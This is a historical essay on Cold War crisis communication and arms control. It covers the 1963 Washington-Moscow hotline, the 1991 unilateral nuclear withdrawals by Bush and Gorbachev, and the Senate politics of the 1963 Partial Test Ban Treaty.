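During the missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other mostly through their embassies, which was slow. On 26 October 1962 a messenger brought Khrushchev's letter offering to remove the missiles to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy dated its translation 7 p.m. Moscow time, according to the telegram reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The State Department passed the text to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy. Translation seems to have taken only about two of those hours, and transmitting and handling the text took the rest.

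Kennedy and Khrushchev ended up communicating through the news media because this was faster. On 27 October the White House cabled Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev and also released it to the press (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). The next day Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy answered the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). But anyone could listen to a broadcast, so the leaders couldn't use it for private bargaining, such as the promise about the missiles in Turkey.

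### An older idea

A direct link was proposed as early as 1958, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). That same year, Western and Communist experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, but they reached no firm conclusions.

In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He asked them to set up a telephone line, open day and night with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), a study by an American army colonel, thousands of readers joined Gorkin's letter-writing campaign. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev publicly endorsed the idea.

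Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained how such a line might prevent a war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that an accident could lead to war only if someone decided to attack. Because striking first was an advantage, each government would fear an attack after an accident or a false alarm and feel pressure to attack before the other did. If a government could tell its enemy that it knew the event was an accident, the enemy might wait. Schelling took the problem partly from a thriller, *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to force his country into a nuclear war and the two governments have to bargain at the last minute.

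Schelling also thought that a serious crisis might make leaders want arms control in a hurry. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, he wrote that success might then depend on understandings the two sides had reached in advance. They should at least have the same idea about "who gets in touch with whom". He therefore saw a communications link partly as a way to prepare for fast negotiations.

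In 1961 Schelling was working for the Defense Department, and he took the idea to Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department, who won over the head of his office. Others in the department did not want a president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, a far-right group, organised a letter-writing campaign against the proposal.

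The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) is the most careful assessment from this period. Its analysts thought a line would be most useful if a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The other side would probably believe a warning, since nobody would begin a surprise attack by sending one weapon and announcing it. But governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague deliberately, the analysts noted, and one leader might make the crisis worse by using the line to demand explanations that the other did not want to give. They also thought Khrushchev might try to pressure Washington by telephoning whenever an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory. In a draft, they added that as long as either side feared a surprise attack, it would heavily discount any reassurance by telephone, because an attacker would say the same thing.

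Both governments nevertheless put better communications into their disarmament plans before the missile crisis. The United States did so in April 1962. On 16 July the Soviet Union amended its draft treaty to include improved communications between heads of government, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Hot Line Agreements*. But the Soviet government would not separate this measure from its plan for general disarmament, so although both sides supported it, it was held up by their wider disagreements over disarmament.

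### Nineteen sessions in Geneva

On 12 December 1962 the American delegation in Geneva submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It listed several measures, including a link between capitals, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Americans suggested keeping the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but did not try to define every situation in which leaders might use it.

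The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, without waiting for general disarmament. Miller reports that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Their guess about Soviet motives is a good one. The two governments had wanted much the same thing since the previous July, and the main change was that the Soviet side would now accept it separately from disarmament. The acceptance was not part of a general improvement in relations, because in the same weeks Khrushchev was refusing to add a single inspection to his test ban offer. The crisis therefore explains the hotline better than it explains the test ban.

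The talks opened on 9 April. Thacher counts nineteen negotiating sessions between 6 May and 20 June, so most of the detailed work probably took little more than six weeks. Semyon Tsarapkin and Charles Stelle, the acting American representative at the disarmament conference, signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. Kennedy said the same day that he hoped "other more encompassing measures" would follow.

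### How the link worked

The body of the *Memorandum of Understanding* is only a few sentences long. Each government was to run the part of the link on its own territory, keep it working at all times and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The rest of the memorandum is an annex about equipment.

Messages travelled over a cable circuit that could carry traffic in both directions at once. Operators normally used the reserve radio circuit to coordinate their work. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side needed machines that could print the other's alphabet. The two governments exchanged four sets of teleprinters, with a year's supply of spare parts, and neither charged the other. Time reported that Averell Harriman brought three tons of hotline equipment when he came to Moscow for the test ban talks in July.

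The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. The machines scrambled a message using a paper tape, and the recipient needed a matching tape to read it. Each government made the tapes for its outgoing messages and gave the matching ones to the other government's embassy in its capital. Thacher says neither side considered using its latest cipher equipment, for fear of revealing what it knew about codes. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* identifies one of the machines as the ETCRRM.

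The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the section from Helsinki to Moscow, and they shared the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

The line was working by the end of August, ten weeks after the agreement was signed. Operators tested it by sending each other messages, which also gave the translators practice. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon sent the rules of golf and praise of chili, and Moscow replied with passages on seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles. The cable was vulnerable to damage. A bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen in April 1965, and a fire in a manhole in Maryland interrupted it the next month. A Finnish farmer is supposed to have ploughed through it, and a thief to have stolen twenty feet of it.

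### Why was it easy to agree?

The hotline limited no weapons and needed no Senate vote. The negotiators could also avoid the argument over inspectors that was then blocking the test ban, because there was no ban to enforce and each government would soon notice if the other stopped answering test messages.

The hotline also served both sides about equally. A Soviet leader had as much need as an American one to explain a stray missile, and the agreement's annex kept the exchange of equipment even, including the spare parts.

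Using text instead of voice answered several objections. Leaders had time to consult advisers before answering, which made it harder to cut out the State Department. A written message also left a record of exactly what the other side had said. But text did not address the CIA's main worry, that a leader might use a quick line to apply pressure.

### The 1967 war

Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, and Alexei Kosygin, who had replaced Khrushchev as premier, were the first leaders known to have used the hotline in a crisis. In June 1967 Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Washington supported Israel, Moscow supported the Arab states, and each feared being drawn into a war with the other. The two leaders exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. FAS credits the line with preventing misunderstandings about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

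The exchange on 10 June was much less reassuring. Johnson had passed on assurances that Israel was stopping its operations in Syria, but Kosygin replied that his own information did not support them. He threatened military action if the fighting did not end within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show he would not be intimidated, according to Robert McNamara, still defense secretary. The danger passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

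The hotline let Kosygin make his threat quickly and directly, which was the kind of pressure the CIA had warned about. It may still have been safer for Johnson to receive a clear threat than to guess at Soviet intentions from troop movements. The speed had another drawback. Miller cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders overlooked an important meeting between their diplomats because reports of it came through slower channels. The two governments also had not used the line in the weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting.

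### Satellites and fax machines

The governments improved the hotline several times without changing its purpose.

| Agreed | Change | In service |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Teleprinters linked by cable, with radio in reserve | 30 August 1963 |
| 30 September 1971 | Two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet | January 1978 |
| 17 July 1984 | Fax machines | 1986 |
| 24 June 1988 | Exchange of diplomatic notes updating the 1984 agreement | – |

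With the satellites, the link no longer depended on cables through other countries. The governments shut down the radio circuit when the satellites came into service but kept the cable as a backup. They had agreed on the upgrade during talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, alongside an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war. The upgrade took more than six years to put into service, compared with ten weeks for the original link.

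Fax machines were a bigger improvement for the people using the hotline. The teleprinters printed 66 words a minute, so a 2,000-word letter took half an hour, about as long as a missile takes to fly between the two countries. Fax machines could send a whole page at once, including maps and charts.

President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline in May 1983, when relations were very poor and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union accepted them after four rounds of talks but would not discuss his other proposals, for a link between the two militaries and faster lines to each country's embassy. Even communications measures were therefore not always easy to agree on. The Soviet government was willing to improve the existing line between the leaders but apparently did not want officers to have their own.

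### Does a hotline reduce danger?

Thacher concludes that crisis communications have helped to deter war. He lists further uses of the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. None of these led to a war between the superpowers, but that is weak evidence for his conclusion, because nobody knows what would have happened without the hotline. In some of these crises, the Americans were not trying to calm things down. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft a hotline message in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said the message he sent about Afghanistan was his toughest as president.

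It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the hotline removed one cause of error, the long wait for a message, for leaders who already wanted to avoid a war. It was a cheap precaution even if they seldom needed it. Schelling himself called it a good idea rather than a great one, and in 1984 he complained that governments had done too little to build on it.

A hotline also works only if someone is willing to answer it, and the American links with China test this more than the link with Moscow does. In March 1971 a White House staff paper suggested proposing a hotline to Beijing and predicted that the Chinese could easily accept. The two governments did not agree on one until 1998. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and, according to Miller, a line for cyber incidents in 2016.

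These lines have not kept the two militaries talking when relations were bad. China cancelled talks between senior commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023.

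Chinese leaders refused to talk as a form of protest, not because the equipment was at fault. They may also have seen little reason to make encounters safer when they objected to American forces operating near China at all. North and South Korea have had a similar problem. When Miller was writing in 2020, they used their hotline for routine business every day, except when it was interrupted in periods of tension, when they needed it most.

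Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders badly wanted to reach each other and could not. They have kept it working since, even when relations were very bad. Washington and Beijing have had no crisis as dangerous, which may be why China has found it easier to leave a call unanswered.

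## How were nuclear weapons withdrawn in 1991 without a treaty?

Unlike the hotline and the test ban, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives needed no formal talks. Bush promised to make most of his cuts whatever Moscow did.

### Who controlled the Soviet warheads?

During the coup of August 1991, American officials were not sure whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the General Staff controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2011). Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that American intelligence agencies noticed "anomalies" in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet land-based missiles. But Soviet commanders put their mobile missiles back in their garages during the coup to show that the turmoil did not threaten peace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*.

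The coup collapsed within days, but American officials still worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union broke up. By September, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan each looked likely to become independent and inherit the nuclear weapons on their territory, Koch writes. When the Soviet Union ended, there were 3,429 warheads for long-range weapons in republics outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Tactical nuclear weapons were a particular concern because they were small, easy to transport and scattered over many bases.

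Corin thinks, in hindsight, that many of these fears were exaggerated. The Soviet military shared them, and by early 1991 it had moved its tactical weapons out of most of the republics. But it had not yet removed all of them from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the three republics that worried the US government most.

### Three weeks in September

Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, began discussing a response as soon as the coup failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Bush was at his holiday home in Maine when he ordered a new disarmament proposal. The Los Angeles Times says he gave the job to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney after returning to Washington in early September, and asked for cuts that the Soviet Union could quickly match.

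Cheney consulted the Joint Chiefs and his civilian advisers and came back with a plan that would have moved the surface fleet's nuclear weapons, and the nuclear cruise missiles on submarines, into storage in the United States. Bush rejected it and asked for a plan that covered all tactical nuclear weapons. On 16 September Cheney returned with the proposals that Bush announced eleven days later.

This account comes from officials who spoke to reporters around the time of the speech, when they had good reason to portray the president as the driving force. But it fits what is known of Cheney's views. He had resisted an attempt by Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to get rid of the army's nuclear artillery shells, and his own first plan did not remove them.

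Few people outside the administration knew about the plan in advance. Koch reports that foreign leaders received letters about it on 27 September, the day of the speech. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin. He asked what they thought, but with only hours left before the speech they could hardly change anything. John Major, the British prime minister, raised two issues. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

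The Air Force took its bombers off alert the next day. For about 35 years, some had stood armed, fuelled and ready to take off at short notice. Defense officials told the Los Angeles Times that rearming them would take at least several hours, and that bringing the fleet home to load nuclear weapons might take three weeks. Bush could therefore have reversed these steps fairly quickly if relations with Moscow had worsened.

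### What had been prepared?

Three weeks was enough partly because American officials had been arguing about these weapons for years. Powell had asked the Joint Staff, which reported to him, to study whether tactical nuclear weapons were still useful. The study recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and conventional artillery had become accurate enough to replace them for most purposes. The Defense Department's policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed this. Scowcroft had wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. The Pentagon had also spent about two years reviewing its nuclear war plans, although that review dealt mainly with long-range weapons.

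The main military reason for the short-range weapons had also disappeared. The United States had put them in Europe to offset the larger conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. In May 1990, two months before NATO's proposal on nuclear artillery, Bush had cancelled new nuclear artillery shells for Europe and a replacement for the short-range Lance missile. Nuclear weapons at sea caused political trouble as well. New Zealand barred American warships because the US Navy would not say which of them carried nuclear weapons.

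Earlier in September 1991, the Senate had voted against paying for two mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Bush cancelled all three in his speech, so some of the weapons he gave up might not have been funded anyway.

The coup gave Bush a reason to overrule the officials who had been defending these weapons. Without the earlier work, he could still have given a speech about disarmament, but his staff would have struggled to produce a detailed list of cuts the armed forces could accept.

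### Gorbachev's reply

On 5 October an American delegation landed in Moscow to explain Bush's proposals and press for a good response. Soon after it arrived, the Soviet foreign ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. Koch says the speech went further than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. Gorbachev also telephoned Bush to explain the cuts, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

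In November, CIA analysts estimated that Gorbachev had promised to destroy or put into central storage almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads, according to an excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media as *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*. The analysts thought he had answered quickly because Soviet officials were worried about nuclear security and because he wanted to show that he was still a credible negotiating partner. They doubted that he could do everything he had promised.

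Bush's offer may have made it easier for Gorbachev to collect nuclear weapons from the republics than if he had acted alone. Koch suggests that their leaders would have been reluctant to hand over weapons that only enlarged the Russian arsenal, but more willing if Moscow was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the United States.

Some of Gorbachev's promises required little change. Soviet bombers were not normally on alert, so taking them off alert changed almost nothing, and he had already planned to retire the submarines included in his offer. He also revived two old Soviet proposals that he probably expected Bush to refuse. One would have put the nuclear weapons of both sides' front-line air forces into storage, which meant removing American bombs from Europe. The other would have eliminated all tactical nuclear weapons at sea. Bush ignored Gorbachev's further call for all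 nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

In January 1992, Bush and Yeltsin went further on long-range weapons. Bush limited production of the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft and ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of new warheads for submarines. Yeltsin stopped production of two types of bomber and specified what share of several kinds of tactical warhead Russia would destroy, which Gorbachev had left vague.

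### What each side promised and did

The table combines details from Koch, Corin and Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Weapons | American pledge | Soviet and Russian pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, about 2,100 | Destroy all, and nuclear land mines | American weapons out of Europe by mid-1992; Soviet weapons out of Ukraine and Belarus by spring 1992; Russian destruction unconfirmed |
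| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove all and destroy many | Remove all and destroy a third | American removal complete by mid-1992, about half destroyed; Russia reported in 2000 that its removal was complete |
| Air-defence warheads | None | Store all and destroy half | Unconfirmed |
| Tactical weapons for aircraft | Cancel one planned missile; NATO later reportedly cut its bombs in Europe from about 1,400 to 700 | Destroy half | About 180 American bombs left in Europe in 2001, by one estimate; Russian destruction unconfirmed |
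| Long-range weapons on alert | Stand down all bombers and 450 missiles | Stand down all bombers and 503 missiles | American forces stood down within days or weeks |

The United States took much of the 1990s to dismantle its warheads because only one plant, Pantex in Texas, could do the work.

The totals are uncertain, especially on the Soviet side. Corin uses estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton University, who put the American stock of tactical weapons at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. For the Soviet Union in 1991 he could give only a range, 15,000 to 21,700, and for Russia in 2001 he estimated 3,590. The combined stock therefore fell by about 16,900 to 23,600 weapons. Corin's own figure of "perhaps 17,000" withdrawn from service is near the bottom of that range.

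Even the American figures are slightly inconsistent. Bush's pledge was supposed to cover 850 Lance warheads, but government documents released later showed that the United States had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

The withdrawals may not have changed the final number of weapons, but their order and speed mattered in late 1991, when the Soviet Union had less than three months left and its successors had yet to agree who would keep which weapons. Sceptics say both governments would have made these cuts anyway. The United States had retired several types of tactical weapon before Bush spoke. In 1999 Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to dismantle were becoming obsolete and would have gone in any case.

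### The treaty signed in July

Bush and Gorbachev had signed START on 31 July 1991, fifty-eight days before Bush's speech. Their governments had been negotiating it, with interruptions, since 1982. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed seven years for the reductions. It included detailed rules for counting the weapons and inspections to check the numbers. It did not come into force until December 1994, more than two years after the United States had finished withdrawing its tactical weapons.

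The START talks were slow partly because each government sought an advantage. Both said they wanted "strategic stability", roughly a balance in which neither side would be tempted to strike first, but they disagreed about which weapons threatened it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the talks, concludes that the final treaty reflected the American view rather than a compromise. Bush avoided this bargaining in September by choosing the American cuts himself. He chose weapons he could do without. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that he had not cut the Trident missile submarines, one of which could destroy the Soviet Union's fifty largest cities.

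The quick pledges also relied on START. Bush took missiles off alert that the treaty already required him to eliminate, and Gorbachev promised to go 1,000 warheads below the START limit. To eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were among the most important weapons on both sides, Bush proposed a formal agreement. This became START II, which was signed in January 1993 but never came into force.

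### Why did Bush take the risk?

In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early (2008) tested five theories against Bush's decision by comparing what each would have predicted about arms control at the end of the Cold War with what happened. They concluded that prospect theory, which comes from psychology, explained the decision best.

According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current situation, and take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Most people would take a certain $50 over an even chance of winning $100. But if they must either lose $50 for certain or take an even chance of losing $100, most gamble, although the average result of the two options is the same. By this theory, Bush accepted the risk of cutting weapons first in 1991 because he thought the situation was getting worse and that caution would also lead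 to losses.

The other theories would explain the decision differently:

- Realism assumes that states seek power and distrust one another, which makes it odd for one to give up weapons before its rival does.
- Neorealism looks to the balance of power among states, so it would point to Soviet decline as the reason the United States could afford to cut.
- The bureaucratic politics model treats policy as a bargain between government departments.
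- Expected utility theory assumes that a leader multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

Cheney's first plan looks like the product of departmental bargaining, and Bush's rejection of it supports Fuhrmann and Early's view that the decision cannot be understood without him. It is harder to show that he was trying to avoid a loss. His government privately feared losing track of Soviet warheads, but his speech was mostly about an opportunity, and prospect theory predicts that people who see a chance of gain will be cautious.

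The risk may also have been smaller than it looked. The officials Koch interviewed said the United States was completely willing to make its cuts even if Moscow did nothing, and that they considered a partial Soviet response far better than none. If the weapons had little military value and half of the naval ones would stay in storage, simply weighing the risks and benefits could have led to the same decision. Prospect theory is more useful for explaining why Bush wanted to go so much further than Cheney's first plan.

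### Pledges that nobody could check

After Gorbachev's speech, officials from the two governments discussed how each side would carry out its pledges. They agreed to exchange progress reports, which was a start on checking compliance. The first reports were detailed, but the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange stopped.

The term "central storage" also caused trouble, because many Americans assumed it meant moving Soviet warheads well away from the bases where troops could use them. Koch finds that it seems to have meant only that a special directorate of the defence ministry, rather than the army, navy or air force, would control the warheads. A Russian officer could therefore say that a warhead was in central storage when an American would have said it was still next to its missile. In a treaty negotiation, the two sides would probably have had to define the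 term.

Russia told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2000 that it was carrying out its pledges fully and would finish dismantling the weapons that year, but it offered no proof. Some reports suggest that Russian forces did not withdraw certain systems until 1996 or 1997. American officials could detect most tests banned by the Partial Test Ban Treaty from abroad, but they could not verify Russia's pledges that way because satellites cannot count warheads inside a bunker. They also had no agreed starting figure, because neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin had published how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union owned.

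In 2020 the American government said for the first time that Russia was not keeping its pledges, The Washington Times (2020) reported. It could not call this a violation, because American officials use that word only for legally binding agreements and use "adherence" for political promises, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The department's 2020 report covered the pledges in about six pages. The 2023 edition had a short chapter on them, and the 2025 edition had none.

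Several Russian officials have denied that the pledges still bind their country even politically. Koch says many of them see the pledges as a reminder of a time when Russia was weak. American senators also lost interest in the method. When they approved New START, a treaty on long-range weapons, in 2010, they required the president to seek negotiated, verifiable cuts in tactical weapons.

President George W. Bush, whose father had made the American pledges in 1991, made the only later attempt to use the same method. In 2001 and 2002 he wanted the United States and Russia to cut their long-range warheads in parallel without a formal treaty. The Russian government insisted on a signed treaty, so the two countries agreed to the short Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no verification measures of its own.

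### What remains in 2026?

Most of the withdrawn weapons have not come back. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said that Russia had "up to 2,000" warheads for tactical weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that this was part of the first American estimate of the whole Russian arsenal made public in more than three decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an independent estimate of 1,477 by the Federation of American Scientists. The two estimates differ by about 500, much less than the 6,700 between the estimates for 1991, and both are well below Handler's 3,590 for 2001. American officials have seen no sign of a large increase, but Russia refuses to negotiate limits on these weapons, which it says make up for NATO's stronger conventional forces.

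The United States now plans to go back on part of its pledge. After 1992 the navy kept its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles in storage, with the option of returning them to attack submarines, and it finished retiring them in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)*. The first Trump administration decided in 2018 to develop a replacement. The navy says its planned Trump-class battleships will be able to launch the new missile, which would put nuclear weapons back on surface ships. ExchangeMonitor's *Shipbuilding plan reveals battleship will be nuclear powered and armed* (2026) reports that the navy wants fifteen of these ships.

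The missile is still in development. *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Wolfe, 2026) calls it one of three critical programmes in the navy office that manages sea-based nuclear weapons. The White House budget request for 2027 did not include it, though *Williams* (Salem, 2026) reports that the head of the agency that makes American warheads expected the 2028 request to include it.

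Both sides of the argument over the missile now appeal to 1991. Defense One's opinion article *Trump's new 'battleship' should not carry nukes* (2025) treats the first President Bush's decision to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships as an example to follow. In *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (2026), Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, accuses the missile's opponents of misreading history. The 1991 pledges were never legally binding, so the debate is about policy rather than law.

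New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, has fared no better. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, although it said it would keep to the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Before the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, a reciprocal unilateral measure much like those of 1991. The American government did not accept, according to the news report *State Department Official*.

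## What did Senate approval cost, and what did the treaty change?

Kennedy needed a two-thirds Senate vote for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, whereas Bush could promise cuts in 1991 without asking the Senate. Because Kennedy had kept the Joint Chiefs out of the Moscow talks, he still had to win them over. The Senate voted on 24 September 1963, seven weeks after the treaty was signed on 5 August.

### Counting votes

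A partial ban had support in the Senate before Harriman went to Moscow. At the end of May, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of one, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the Soviet Union refused, they wanted the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere and under water anyway. Kennedy would need about twice as many votes for the Senate to approve a treaty.

Senior officials discussed Congress on 21 July, while the talks were still under way. According to John McCone's record, which the State Department published, Robert McNamara suggested a paper on whether the ban was in the national interest. McCone replied that it was too late to ask and that the press would find out. He wanted a paper with only the arguments in favour, and the others agreed.

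McCone then sounded out senators. Clinton Anderson told him that Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would support the treaty, but at dinner that evening Jackson would not commit himself. Jackson was so angry with McNamara about the TFX, a new warplane, that McCone thought he might oppose the treaty.

Kennedy believed he needed strong public support to persuade the Senate. He made his case on television the day after the negotiators initialled the text, and lobbied doubtful Republicans. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits him with convincing "a fearful public and a divided Senate". The public may not have needed much convincing. A week before the talks opened, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that only 17 percent opposed a test ban agreement with the Soviet Union. Of the 73 percent in favour, 26 percentage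 points came from people who attached conditions, mostly that the Soviet Union keep its word or accept inspection. The Democratic Party reprinted the article. Harris had asked about a ban in general, so his figures don't measure how many people the later campaign won over.

### Teller and the Joint Chiefs

Edward Teller, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, was a prominent opponent of the treaty. He wanted testing to continue and had long argued that a country could hide underground explosions. That was a reason to reject a comprehensive ban, but the 1963 treaty allowed all underground tests. In 1958 Teller had looked for a way to exempt some underground tests from a partial ban, according to a document Burr and Montford describe. Other opponents worried about cheating in remote places. According to Kimball and Boese, McNamara recalled a military argument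 that the Soviet Union could test behind the moon.

The Chiefs could do Kennedy more harm than Teller could. Burr and Montford think the treaty would have failed if they had testified against it. On 12 August they came out in favour. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they said they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions and judged this treaty against four criteria:

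- The Soviet Union should have no important lead in weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating should not seriously affect the military balance.
- The United States should be able to withdraw without undue delay.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two criteria, it should bring advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did poorly on the first. The Chiefs found that the Soviet Union was ahead in the most powerful weapons and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests, while Soviet scientists could probably close the American lead in small tactical weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs accepted this partly because they thought existing American weapons were powerful enough, but mainly for political reasons. They wrote that if the treaty helped to divide the Soviet Union from China, that would be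 "a major political achievement". They worried most that "euphoria" would make the West less willing to pay for defence.

In return for their support, they asked for four safeguards, which were steps the United States could take without breaking the treaty.

| Safeguard | What the administration promised in 1963 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Underground testing | A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme | American tests continued until September 1992 |
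| Weapons laboratories | Modern buildings and research that would keep good scientists | In 1993 Congress created a programme to preserve their skills without testing |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | First tests within two to six months of a decision, depending on the type | Officials cut the programme in 1969 and 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993 |
| Monitoring | Better detection of tests and better intelligence on Soviet and Chinese weapons | The Senate kept this in 1990 as two separate safeguards |

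Senators wanted these promises in writing. On 23 August Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that underground tests would serve as many as possible of the purposes of the tests the treaty banned. His letter is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed hearing in October. On 9 September the Senate party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, asked Kennedy for a statement of his own. He replied the next day with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on the safeguards and several other subjects. He said the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in war or change the status of East Germany, and he promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty.

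The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* says the letter was instrumental in winning over Dirksen, a Republican, and with him the Senate. The treaty passed by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed. Kennedy may therefore have promised more than he had to, but nobody knows how many votes he would have had without the Chiefs' support.

Some senators had also feared a secret deal. In a speech reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator cited Kennedy's assurance that he had made no further concessions to the Soviet Union. If Llewellyn Thompson did tell the Soviet side before the talks that the United States would hold back on underground testing, the Chiefs' first safeguard nearly reversed that position.

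### The bill for the safeguards

Glenn Seaborg told Congress on 31 October that the Atomic Energy Commission expected to spend about $121 million over 20 months to be ready to resume atmospheric tests, and then $20 million to $25 million a year. The $121 million consisted of $18 million to equip aircraft, $22 million for construction in the Pacific and $81 million for instruments, rockets, other equipment and exercises. The Defense Department would spend another $42 million on Johnston Island, a Pacific test base, mostly on dredging to enlarge the island.

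The commission also raised its underground testing budget for the 1964 fiscal year, when the ban took effect, from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. Together with the readiness programme, this brought its spending on weapons testing that year to $203.8 million, more than double the original estimate of $94.0 million. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, thought all four safeguards would eventually need about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year.

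The laboratories used the occasion to get things they had wanted for years. Seaborg asked for twelve building projects costing $17.9 million, including a $255,000 cafeteria extension at Livermore and a health and safety laboratory at Los Alamos that the government's budget office had turned down. An Atomic Energy Commission general explained that the government wanted to show the staff that weapons work was "still important to this country".

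The United States never used its readiness to test in the atmosphere. The military learned so much from underground tests that it had less need of atmospheric ones, and in 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the commitment to a "basic capability". Readiness may have discouraged the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty with a sudden series of tests, as it had broken the moratorium in 1961. It certainly helped to reassure the Chiefs, who had worried about that.

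### Testing after 1963

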